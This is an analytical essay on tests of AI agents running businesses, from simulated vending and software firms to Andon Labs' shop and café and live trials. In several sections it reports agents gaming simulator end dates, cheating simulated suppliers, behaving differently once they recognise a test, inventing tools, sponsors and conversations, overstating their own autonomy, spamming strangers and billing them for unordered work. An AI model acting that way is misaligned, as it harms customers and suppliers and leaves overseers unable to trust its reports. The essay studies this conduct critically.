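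The method can also separate good decisions from bad ones within a single run. Gemini 3.5 Flash made a margin of 31.5% on one product after working out the full cost of delivery to Brazil. On another product it underestimated the delivery costs and lost 37%. A tester who saw only the total wouldn't know that the agent could calculate these costs correctly but didn't always do so.

Tracing money back to a decision can overstate how much the decision earned. If a café prints a coupon and twenty customers use it, tracing credits the coupon with all twenty sales, although some of those customers would have come anyway. Pan and colleagues can avoid this problem as testers do in Freeciv, by saving the whole market along with the agent's files and replaying from that point with a different decision. With enough replays to average out luck, the difference in profit shows what the decision was worth.

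These simulations also measure separate skills, and a model's results on those don't always match its total profit. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of buyers' inquiries into orders, compared with 57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but made much less money than Gemini overall. Gemini was the most profitable model, but it paid an average of $2,900 in fines for trading without the required permits, so a café owner who insisted that the agent break no laws would have to reject it. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid no such fines.

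### Exploiting the simulator

An agent can also score well by finding a weakness in the simulation. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, so an agent may win a discount with promises that a real wholesaler wouldn't believe. In CEO-Bench, explicit formulas determine almost everything, including whether a customer subscribes.

Formulas don't prevent an agent from taking advantage of the end date, though. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gradually ran its customer base down to zero by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers midway through. Both count as successes because only the final cash matters. Someone who wanted the business to continue after day 500 would prefer Fable 5's company, which kept its customers into the final week.

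Pan and colleagues looked for shortcuts by changing one part of a fixed strategy at a time. Setting prices to cover all costs earned about $50,000 more than charging extreme markups, and pricing close to cost earned less than either. Sensible policies also did best in the other four parts of the business they checked. Designers of other simulators should run this useful test too, but it can only cover the shortcuts they think of.

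Some agents misbehave because the people they would harm are simulated. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In the September runs, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier might stop delivering or go to court, so profit made this way is poor evidence of skill at running a shop.

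Recognising a test can also lower a model's score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese article from November, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details of the demand model from the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came 12th. The rules do include dishonest suppliers, so its suspicions were partly right. The result shows how Fable 5.2 behaves when it treats the task as an exam, and it might place larger orders for a real shop.

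According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' researchers accept that the models can detect that they are in a simulation, and that the findings are too anecdotal to rank the models' reliability with confidence. Co-founder Lukas Petersson still doesn't think people should dismiss the bad behaviour as part of a game, because a person can usually tell a game from real life and nobody has shown that current models can. His argument is a good reason to investigate a model that cheats suppliers in a simulator, but a weaker reason to trust one that doesn't, since that model may be behaving well only because it is being tested.

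### What a simulator leaves out

CEO-Bench represents the whole product with a single number for quality, and the agent doesn't have to deal with security, legal compliance or investors. In YC-Bench, the agent can't hire or fire anyone, and it gets exact figures for the size of each job and the speed of each employee. Business Arena doesn't test whether an agent can operate a real online shop or inbox.

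A more basic omission in all of these simulators is that the agent never has to discover a problem nobody anticipated, because the tools, as in EconEvals, show it which kinds of facts matter. Most of the uncertainty is also what Knight called measurable risk, although the agent doesn't know the odds.

The case for using simulators first is still strong. Pan and colleagues argue that a mistake in a live business can waste real money, mislead customers or break the law, and that no tester can hold a real market constant while trying a second model. Fable 5's best run of NovaMind cost only $265 in model fees for 500 simulated days of running a company. A tester can also schedule events that are rare in reality, such as having a simulated café lose its main supplier every March.

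Simulated businesses can be run repeatedly under the same conditions, which makes them useful for testing whether a new model or a better way of taking notes improves results, even if the simulation is unrealistic. Repetition doesn't help much with predicting what an agent would earn in a real business. More runs give a more precise estimate of its profit in the simulator, but the simulator may be wrong about how customers behave.

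Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If an agent repeatedly goes bankrupt in several simplified businesses, even with a scaffold that suits it, it is unlikely to do better in a more complicated real one. An agent that succeeds in all of them may not have met the kind of problem that would make it fail. Researchers could test how well the scores carry over by having the same ten models run both simulated and real shops and comparing the rankings. Models behave differently in a simulation, and the Andon Labs slide lists two possible remedies: making the simulation more realistic or putting the models in the real world.

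## Giving a system a real shop to run

Andon Labs has tried the second remedy several times, first with a fridge in an office and later with a gift shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm. Real customers don't follow a programmer's formula, so an agent can't profit from a flaw in it. But people do part of the work in each of these businesses and sometimes step in when the agent makes a bad decision, so profit alone doesn't show how well the agent manages.

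### Who does what

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a mini-fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. Employees of Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails. The customers were real, but because the wholesaler wasn't, the trial couldn't show how Claudius would cope with one that wanted to cheat it.

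A street shop needs more people to run it. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that at Andon Market, the gift shop, an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Andon Labs signed the lease. It also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the worker's pay.

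An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't sign a lease or pay a fine. Responsibility to customers is harder to settle. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. The obvious answer is the company that owns the café, but it would then be responsible for thousands of decisions that none of its employees made.

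### A month of losses

Claudius lost money, though it was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for sensitive items. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. The accounts don't include the missed profit of $85 because they record only completed sales.

The largest recorded loss came from cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost.

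Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If a drink costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3, the shop makes 60 cents at full price but loses 15 cents after the discount. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The episode resembles the breakdowns in the first version of Vending-Bench, so the simulation results had given some warning of how a real shop could go wrong.

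Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business. The company expected better tools and clearer instructions to fix many of the mistakes, and it tried both later in 2025.

### What helped in phase two

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) lists its new tools: a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before placing an order. Claudius's stock list now always showed what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

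Anthropic counts the new procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius used to answer requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The procedures made it check both with its research tools first. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic.

Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved nearly nine in ten requests for lenient treatment of customers and tripled the number of refunds. A refund on a $10 item costs the shop the full $10 in revenue, while a 20% discount costs it $2. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

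A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this worked partly because the two agents had clearly separate jobs. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, and doing so became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser engraving machine. If Andon Labs didn't charge the shop for the machine, the profit on those cubes is overstated.

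The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions in the same period. Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have helped the shop even with the old model. Anthropic could have measured the effect of the procedures by using them only in the New York shop for a month, then only in the London shop.

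### Reporters as customers

Anthropic next let Wall Street Journal journalists try both versions of the system in their newsroom, where it had no control over the customers. The journalists talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Saporiti recounts in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* that the giveaways included snacks and a PlayStation 5.

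The newsroom exaggerates the danger, because most customers of an ordinary shop don't try to trick the agent running it. But even a few who do can wipe out the profit. Suppose a shop makes $1 on each honest customer and loses $50 to each one who talks the agent into a free item. If one customer in a hundred does this, the shop makes $99 − $50 = $49 per hundred customers. If two do, it makes $98 − $100, a loss of $2.

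Andon Labs' agents may have become harder to fool since then. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested an agent called Vendo. They asked it for firearms and marijuana, and one forged a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff. Vendo refused. However, AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the Wall Street Journal reporters mostly wanted ordinary goods for free. Vendo's refusals are therefore only weak evidence that an agent would also refuse to give away something like a PlayStation.

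### Keeping a log of human help

Project Vend's agents needed people to catch their mistakes as well as to fill the fridge. When a customer asked to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions for January, both Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 US law banning onion futures. When Claudius heard that people were stealing from the fridge, it tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until somebody pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

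Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a rescue that averted a larger loss. By then the company had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000. One agent held a "Happy Hour" and sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also let a customer buy $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. After somebody questioned the plan, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. The final bank balance alone would not show how close the business had come to losing that money.

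A proper log would have an entry for each time a person corrects the agent, approves a decision or does a job for it. The entry would include the time this took, what the agent would have done otherwise, and whether the agent had asked for help. Here is how a tester might record four real cases:

| The agent's action | The human help | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the fridge to be restocked | Andon Labs did it for a fee | Ordinary running cost |
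| Wrote to MIT about buying algorithms for a customer | A reviewer stopped the email | Error of judgement, small cost |
| Agreed to an onion futures contract | An employee explained the law | Illegal contract avoided |
| Promised $493,000 of goods for $40 | Someone questioned the plan and Andon Labs advised | Bankruptcy avoided, partly because the agent asked |

The tester could then draw up two sets of accounts, one showing the actual result and one estimating the result without help. The second set would be uncertain, because the agent might have noticed its mistake later on its own. But it would still be more informative than the safety report's statement that no agent made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention".

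The log should include approvals that changed nothing. An agent needs less supervision if a reviewer stops one of its 200 emails than if the reviewer stops 50, though customers may see equally sensible emails in both cases.

Staff can also help without intending to. Felix, who works at Andon Market, sometimes ignores Luna's instruction to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. This corrects Luna's decision, but an ordinary message log wouldn't show it.

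Luna can't keep the log itself, because agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claimed that it makes most of its decisions without human input, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing the staff schedule, and that it turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. A reporter for SFGate, a San Francisco news site, had the opposite impression, that people have to rubber-stamp every decision. An agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 told Andon Labs that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and kept describing this nonexistent tool in detail when the company questioned it.

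Andon Labs already uses other language models to search the agents' messages for misbehaviour. It would need to record its own employees' actions just as carefully.

### Andon Market

Andon Market opened in April 2026. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and told it to turn a profit, though the founders didn't expect one, according to SFist (2026). Luna found painters, gave them instructions by phone and had the shop ready on time, but forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026) describes a visit that month, when the shop had empty windows, no sign, no price tags and many candles.

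Luna forecast a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By the end of April, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) had called the shop "reportedly profitable", while a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report put its loss at about $13,000. In September, screens in the shop showed that Luna had $60,000 left of its original $100,000. Sales were far below the cost of running the model, so Luna's forecast was wrong.

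It is harder to say how much of the loss is Luna's fault. Andon Labs chose the premises, and the rent is $7,500 a month, or about $37,500 for the first five months, which almost equals the $40,000 loss. Two full-time workers at, say, $20 an hour would have cost about another $35,000. A shop with so few customers can't have earned enough to pay for both, so the balance on the screens probably leaves out the rent, the wages or both. If only the rent is missing, the actual loss is about $77,500, and nearly half of that is rent Luna had no say in.

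Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is $250 a day, and the two workers in this example would cost about $230, which leaves about $20 for everything else. The $500 therefore makes sense only as what the shop earns after paying for its goods. If the goods cost half their selling price, the shop needs about $1,000 a day in sales to break even.

Even excluding rent, Luna's record looks poor. The shop is well placed for passing trade, yet SFGate's reporter was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon. When a reporter from IEEE Spectrum spoke to Felix an hour into his shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything. If people walk past a shop or leave without buying anything, the likely causes include its window and its stock, both of which Luna chose.

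Luna has done better with staff, but has needed help. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a lateness policy itself, then forgotten it, and needed a reminder before it acted. Most managers would probably have dismissed the worker sooner. Felix calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when employees need time off, though he also feels he is almost running the shop himself while an AI works through a checklist.

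In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders deny wanting to build a chain of such shops and argue that AI-run businesses are coming whatever they do. In September, however, Andon Labs released a preview of Pion, an agent for running any company, so it now has a product to promote. Publicity could distort the experiment even if the company's figures are accurate. An owner who mainly wants attention can afford to keep an unprofitable shop open, and amusing mistakes may bring in customers that a competent manager wouldn't get.

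### Two verdicts on one café

The café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026 with Mona running on a version of Google's Gemini. On 12 May, Landymore (2026) judged in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona was driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

PYMNTS and Landymore covered much the same weeks but judged the café differently. PYMNTS looked at the café's results two weeks after opening, when sales had reached 44,000 kronor, according to a post by Sensemaker, a social media user. Landymore looked at what the project had spent since it began. The café had taken in about $5,700 in sales by then, but less than $5,000 of its roughly $21,000 budget remained. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs.

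The operating result leaves out set-up costs, so someone could use the same bank statement to call the café a success or a failure, depending on which bills they count as set-up. If the café's sales went into the same account as its budget, it spent about $21,700 in total, with $16,000 coming from the budget and $5,700 from sales. If $16,000 of this was for set-up, running costs were $5,700 and the café broke even. If set-up cost only $10,000, running costs were $11,700 and the café made an operating loss of $6,000 in less than a month.

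Landymore blames needless supplies for much of the spending, but this is probably wrong. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, which at a few cents each would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars. Its mistakes with bread may have cost more. On some days it ordered too much, and on others it missed the deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Those lost sales are easier to overlook than the gloves, which are on display.

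Mona was better at dealing with people and officials. It arranged the electricity and internet, and got the permits for serving food and putting tables outside. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak started a display of its worst purchases, but he also called it a surprisingly good boss and said the job was nicer than his jobs at other cafés (Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*).

By autumn the café was clearly failing. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. In its first weeks it had 50 to 80 customers a day, so even if each sale now served two people, it had lost more than half of its customers. Curiosity probably accounted for much of the success reported in May.

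Tuutti also found that on many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned in revenue. This comparison makes the model look worse than it is, because the café's main problem is that hardly anyone buys coffee there, which cheaper AI wouldn't solve. Sales of 44,000 kronor in two weeks, from 50 to 80 customers a day, come to roughly 40 to 60 kronor per customer. At that rate, ten sales would bring in about 500 kronor, or around $50, which is much less than a human manager's daily pay.

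More than one model may have run the shop during the decline. In July, Sensemaker warned readers against concluding "Gemini bad, GPT good", which suggests that Andon Labs had also tried one of OpenAI's GPT models. If the company changed the model as the novelty wore off, comparing sales before and after would favour Gemini, because it ran the shop when curiosity was drawing more customers. A fairer comparison would switch between the models every week or two for several months.

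### Why the vending machine went better

Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, is much more positive about the office vending machine. He told Fortune in June 2026 that after six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and he gave no profit figures. But Anthropic had already reported that loss-making weeks were rare by the end of 2025, and models have improved since. An agent now quite plausibly runs this kind of business about as well as a person would.

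An office vending machine is an unusually easy business to run, though. It has no shop front to design, no baristas to schedule and no $7,500 rent. Its customers work in the building, so it doesn't have to attract them from the street. Cola keeps for months, so an agent that orders too much can sell the rest later, whereas a café has to throw away yesterday's sandwiches.

The customers also tell the agent what they want. With payment links, an employee can request a T-shirt on Slack and pay $30 before the agent orders it for $15. The agent makes $15 with no risk of unsold stock. Such orders avoid the newsvendor problem because demand is known before the agent buys anything. A café that sells to passersby can't collect their orders and payments days in advance.

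In one respect, a shop is harder to run in an office than on the street. Andon Labs reported that on most days, people at every location tried several times to trick the agents. An agent that makes a profit in such an office has therefore handled a problem that few café managers face.

Petersson accepts that the agents do better when the operation is simpler. He considers the café and the shop messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. When Vendo received dozens of requests at once in the trial at Fortune, it lost several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

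### The missing human manager

Nobody knows how much better a human manager would have done with the two street businesses, because Andon Labs hasn't had one run the same shops with the same money. The results therefore don't show that AI can't run a shop. The café is hard to find, and one visitor walked past its entrance twice, according to Business Today. A human manager might have put up a bigger sign in the first week. Or the street may be too quiet for another café, in which case an experienced manager would have lost money too.

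Andon Labs could rent a second shop nearby and give a person the same $100,000. One pair of shops wouldn't be enough to measure the effect of location, but it would at least rule out the largest errors. If the person's shop also had two visitors an hour, Luna would look much less incompetent.

A cheaper approach is to have a human shadow the AI, reversing Petersson's advice that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one. Each morning, an experienced café manager would read the same messages as Mona and write down an order that nobody carries out. If Mona orders 50 sandwiches and sells 35, and the manager would have ordered 40, the manager's order would have wasted 5 sandwiches instead of 15, saving 10 euros at 1 euro each. The exercise would take a few minutes a day and give the café a human baseline for its daily orders after a few months.

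The comparison fails when Mona runs out of sandwiches, because nobody knows how many more would have sold with a larger order. A shadow manager also can't test a new price or a bigger sign, because customers see only Mona's prices and signs.

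## Asking a system to start a business and make money

Andon Labs decided that Luna would run a shop and Mona a café, and picked the premises for both. A harder test gives the system some money and leaves it to decide what to sell and find customers.

### Suleyman's million-dollar test

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI, proposed in 2023 that testers give an AI $100,000 and see whether it can make $1 million. He meant this to replace the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. He complained that the Turing test does not show "what the system can do or understand", including whether it can plan over long periods (Fortune, 2023).

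Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* explains that, in the new test, the AI has to research an opportunity in online retail, generate blueprints for a product and find a manufacturer. Suleyman calls the ability to do such things with minimal human intervention "artificial capable intelligence", and considers it a more achievable goal than AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reports his forecast that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years. By the end of 2025 Anthropic's agents were designing and selling T-shirts, so he was roughly right about the products, but people still did the physical work and caught many of the mistakes.

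One objection is that a system could pass by luck, by winning a single fair bet that has a one in ten chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million. If seven systems each placed such a bet, the chance that at least one would pass is 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). Requiring a product rules out gambling, but *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes a January 2026 version of Suleyman's test that drops this requirement and requires only that an agent make the money legally. Repeating the test would help, since a system that relied on this bet would pass twice in a row only one time in 100.

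Hackaday (2023) suggests that a simple script for picking investment funds might also do well. At a return of 7% a year, the script would need 34 years to reach the target, so the deadline matters as much as the sum. Hackaday also points out that most people would fail the test and so, by this measure, aren't intelligent. That is a good reason not to read much into a failure, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from repeated success, because passing can be informative even if few people pass.

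The word "legally" addresses another objection, that fraud may be the quickest way to make a million, but it helps only if somebody checks how the money was made. "Minimal" human intervention is harder to define. Someone has to open the bank account for the AI. If that person also suggests the product and calls the manufacturer, the AI has skipped the hardest steps, and nobody could tell that from the final balance.

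### One day with a live app

Nobody has published a full run of Suleyman's test, but smaller versions exist. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes one from July 2026, in which the research group gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a business that already had a product, a simple iPhone app called GutCheck with 61 users. The group told the agent to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours and gave it its own computer, an email address and $350.

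The agent finished with 66 users, no new revenue and $250.50 in its account. The headline loss was $447, but only $99.50 left the account. The other $347.50 was most likely the cost of running the model, which Bottleneck Labs paid separately. The agent read 320.7 million tokens, so this would be about $1.08 per million, a plausible price. The group also included model costs in the headline loss for its next trial.

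The $99.50 was spent on a campaign to recruit 50 paid testers, and the agent encouraged them to buy the app. Spending like this can make a business appear to grow when nobody wants the product. Some of the five new users may have been testers.

Much of what went wrong was outside the agent's control. Bot screening kept it off the forums where a person would have announced the app, login errors stopped it from advertising through Apple and Meta, and the bank's card-issuing service was broken. When the agent asked the founder of a patient group for permission to mention the app on the group's website, he agreed. The site then blocked the agent, so he posted the message himself.

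Other problems were the agent's own fault. It lost three hours because it didn't notice that its web browser had used up the computer's memory. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting from a discounted $4.99 a year and ending at zero. With about 60 users, it couldn't learn which price was best from two hours at each. Even if all 66 users had paid $4.99, the $329 in revenue probably wouldn't have covered the cost of the model.

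The agent's engineering impressed Bottleneck Labs. The agent immediately checked the app's cash, users and subscriptions, found parts of the code to improve, and correctly decided that finding users mattered more.

### Seven agents and eleven visitors

In its next trial, published in September, the group let the agents choose their own businesses. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got 72 hours, $300, a computer, a bank account and a way to take payments. The instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

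The agents made no money, apart from $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself. Their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20. Running the models cost $2,833.35, according to the German trade publication etailment. That is about $405 per agent, more than each had available to invest.

The business ideas were reasonable for someone with $300, since none of those described needed inventory. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit computer code, GPT-5.6 Sol offered to improve a company's web page within 48 hours, and two other agents offered to write CVs. A language model can do most of this work itself. The difficulty was that nobody had heard of these businesses.

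The agents sent strangers 2,797 emails, many to people who had posted in a public forum that they were looking for work. One recipient complained of getting about three a day. Two agents billed people a total of $12,431 for work that nobody had ordered. Qwen billed $12,350 of that. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and stopped both agents. Meta's Muse 1.2 ordered 6,000 fake page views and at one point did nothing for more than 40 hours.

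If the recipients of these invoices had paid 3% of the total, the seven businesses together would have ended the trial with more cash than they started with. A tester who looked only at the bank balances would have recorded this as progress. The instruction didn't say that the money had to be earned honestly, though most people would assume it. Adding Suleyman's "legally" to the instruction would make the next trial easier to interpret, because an agent that still billed strangers would be breaking an explicit rule.

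The lack of revenue is weaker evidence than the agents' conduct, because all seven businesses together had only 11 genuine visitors. If one visitor in 50 buys something, a respectable rate for an unknown website, there is an 80% chance that none of the 11 would buy anything (0.98¹¹). The businesses could therefore have been quite good and still sold nothing. etailment reports 48 visitors to GPT-5.6 Sol's site alone after the agent spent $58 on advertising, so the count of 11 presumably excludes bots. Even if all 48 were genuine, there is a 38% chance that none would buy anything. One of the 48 started a $19 order but never paid.

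A little evidence suggests that the work had some value. A programmer who tried Qwen's code audit wrote publicly that he found it useful, though he got it free in exchange for the mention.

According to etailment, Bottleneck Labs considers all seven models unfit to run a business autonomously and will run future experiments only in simulation. The agents will then no longer email strangers. But these agents failed at finding customers, and in a simulation the programmer decides how hard that is.

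### Fifteen businesses before Christmas

The newest direct test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, ended better, though still without a profit. Each model thinks up businesses and launches them for real customers, and the models are compared by profit. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each started five businesses, each with its own website.

SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of machine-written summaries from early December, reports that each business started with $1,000, that the test lasted 77 hours, and that two of the models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The average losses it reports match those on Andon Labs' page, which is some reason to trust the other details.

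| Business | Developer of the model | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up | Anthropic | 4 | $177 |
| Rescheck Desk | Anthropic | 4 | $134 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | Anthropic | 2 | $503 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | Anthropic | 1 | $104 |
| Tacky & Bright | Anthropic | 0 | $95 |
| Exhibit Volume | OpenAI | 0 | $18 |
| Shack Atlas | OpenAI | 0 | $30 |
| Nolan Drawing Office | OpenAI | 0 | $64 |
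| Jolly Take | OpenAI | 0 | $81 |
| Gathered Portrait | OpenAI | 0 | $254 |
| ClearLoad | Google | 1 | $265 |
| Pine & Crew | Google | 0 | $130 |
| Hearthwish | Google | 0 | $273 |
| Giltpost | Google | 0 | $303 |
| DayRun Print | Google | 0 | $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average result, a loss of $89 per business, compared with $203 for Claude and $256 for Google's model. SnipVote attributes this to Astra's avoiding advertising and sales altogether. But an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have lost nothing and beaten all fifteen businesses. Over three days, a ranking by profit favours the model that spends least, and is weak evidence of which model could build a business.

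Claude's five businesses made 11 sales, worth $698 according to SnipVote, or about $63 each. They lost $1,013 overall, so they must have spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale. At the same prices and total spending, they would have needed 27 sales to break even. Some of the spending probably went on setting up the businesses, and a longer trial would spread that cost over more customers.

Advertising alone doesn't explain Claude's lead. Google's model made one sale despite spending at least $1,282, the amount it lost. (SnipVote credits only Claude with revenue, so that customer may have got a refund or ordered later.) Luck is a less likely explanation than the trial's small size might suggest. Four of Claude's five businesses sold something and none of Astra's did. If chance had decided which four of these ten businesses made a sale, all four would belong to the same model only one time in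 21.

Claude may also have chosen better markets. Judging by their names, three of its four businesses with customers sold something that people need by a deadline or for an official purpose: funeral programmes, translations and, probably, the REScheck reports that show whether a new American house meets energy rules. Someone who needs a funeral programme today has little time to compare printers, so an unknown firm has a chance. Several of the businesses without sales, such as Hearthwish and Gathered Portrait, sound like gift shops, which compete with thousands of others.

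A business in a well-chosen market can still lose money. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales but lost half its capital, more than any other business in the test. Santa Picked Up had four customers, but if the trial took place shortly before its results appeared in December, that number is a poor guide to its sales in January.

Astra's lack of sales is not due to weak general skills. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), it came first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. For each task, somebody already wants the work done, so the benchmark does not test whether a system can find customers.

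Selling to 11 strangers within about three days of having the idea is still an achievement, and more than any agent managed in Bottleneck Labs' trials. The sales would be weaker evidence if some customers bought out of curiosity about the experiment. Andon Labs now links to all fifteen websites, so any sales since the links went up would need to be counted separately.

### Ventures that earned money

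Agents have earned money for longer periods, but with more help. The most successful case is the office vending machine that Lukas Petersson praised to Fortune. However, its customers were already in the building, and Andon Labs may help the agents that run its machines with ordering as well as restocking.

Andon Labs also gave four models a radio station each, with $20 and instructions to develop a personality and make a profit. The agents bought songs, scheduled programmes and answered listeners' calls. Bug's *Može li umjetna inteligencija samostalno voditi radio stanicu?*, a Croatian report, puts the four stations' combined revenue at a few hundred dollars over five months. If the total was $300, that is an average of $15 a month per station. The agents quickly spent the money on more songs. At one point Claude's station had 17 listeners and GPT's had two.

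People at Andon Labs chose radio as the business and provided the means to broadcast, although the stations' web pages carried the label "No human in the loop". Press coverage of the experiment probably also brought in some of the listeners. Webmasto's *Yapay zeka ajanları şimdi de radyo yayını yapıyor*, a Turkish report, says that Gemini sold a sponsorship for $45, while Grok claimed to have sponsors that didn't exist.

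Polsia charges founders for agents that launch and run their businesses, so its own revenue doesn't measure whether those businesses make money. According to The Next New Thing, a newsletter, each founder pays $50 a month, brings the idea, makes some key decisions and pays for any advertising. With 1,000 founders, Polsia would take in $50,000 a month even if none of their businesses sold anything. The newsletter calls the revenue from the businesses' own customers disappointing.

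None of these agents chose a business, found its customers and also made a profit. Claude came closest in Make Me a Million-Bench, where it chose businesses and found customers but didn't make a profit.

### No customers or no skill?

The agents may have failed to make money because they were bad at business, or they may have been competent but lacked the reputation, working accounts, existing customers and time that an established business has. An owner who already has a shop and a list of customers could do well with the same agent if it lacked only those things, but an agent that was bad at business would probably damage the shop too.

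The simulations offer some support for the first explanation. GPT-6 Astra made the most money in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, where the program sends customers to the machine every day. A later version of the model sold nothing in Make Me a Million-Bench. A new website starts with no such supply of customers, and the 11 visitors in Bottleneck Labs' second trial also fit this explanation.

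But a system can fail to make money even when it is given a market. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went broke running the software company in CEO-Bench, although the simulation contained plenty of potential customers. Systems can also fail when given more time. In *AI Startup Race Week 1 Results*, a blogger gave seven agents $100 each to build a software business. In the first week they spent $70 of the $700 and found no customers. Although nobody was blocking them, one agent wrote 412 blog posts but spent 28 sessions writing to the wrong help file, and another declared itself ready to launch and then waited for permission to start.

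The two explanations also overlap, because starting a business is largely about gaining access to customers. Human founders also begin without a reputation. An agent can cause its own lack of access, as Grok and Qwen did when they sent so many emails that the providers cut them off. Still, most human founders have friends, a telephone, identity documents and long-standing accounts, and the agents had none of these.

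To weigh the two explanations properly, we need to know how people would do under the same conditions. If one in ten businesses started by competent people in 77 hours made a profit, fifteen such businesses would all lose money 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵), and the result of Make Me a Million-Bench would be unremarkable. If one in three made a profit, all fifteen would lose money only about 0.23% of the time.

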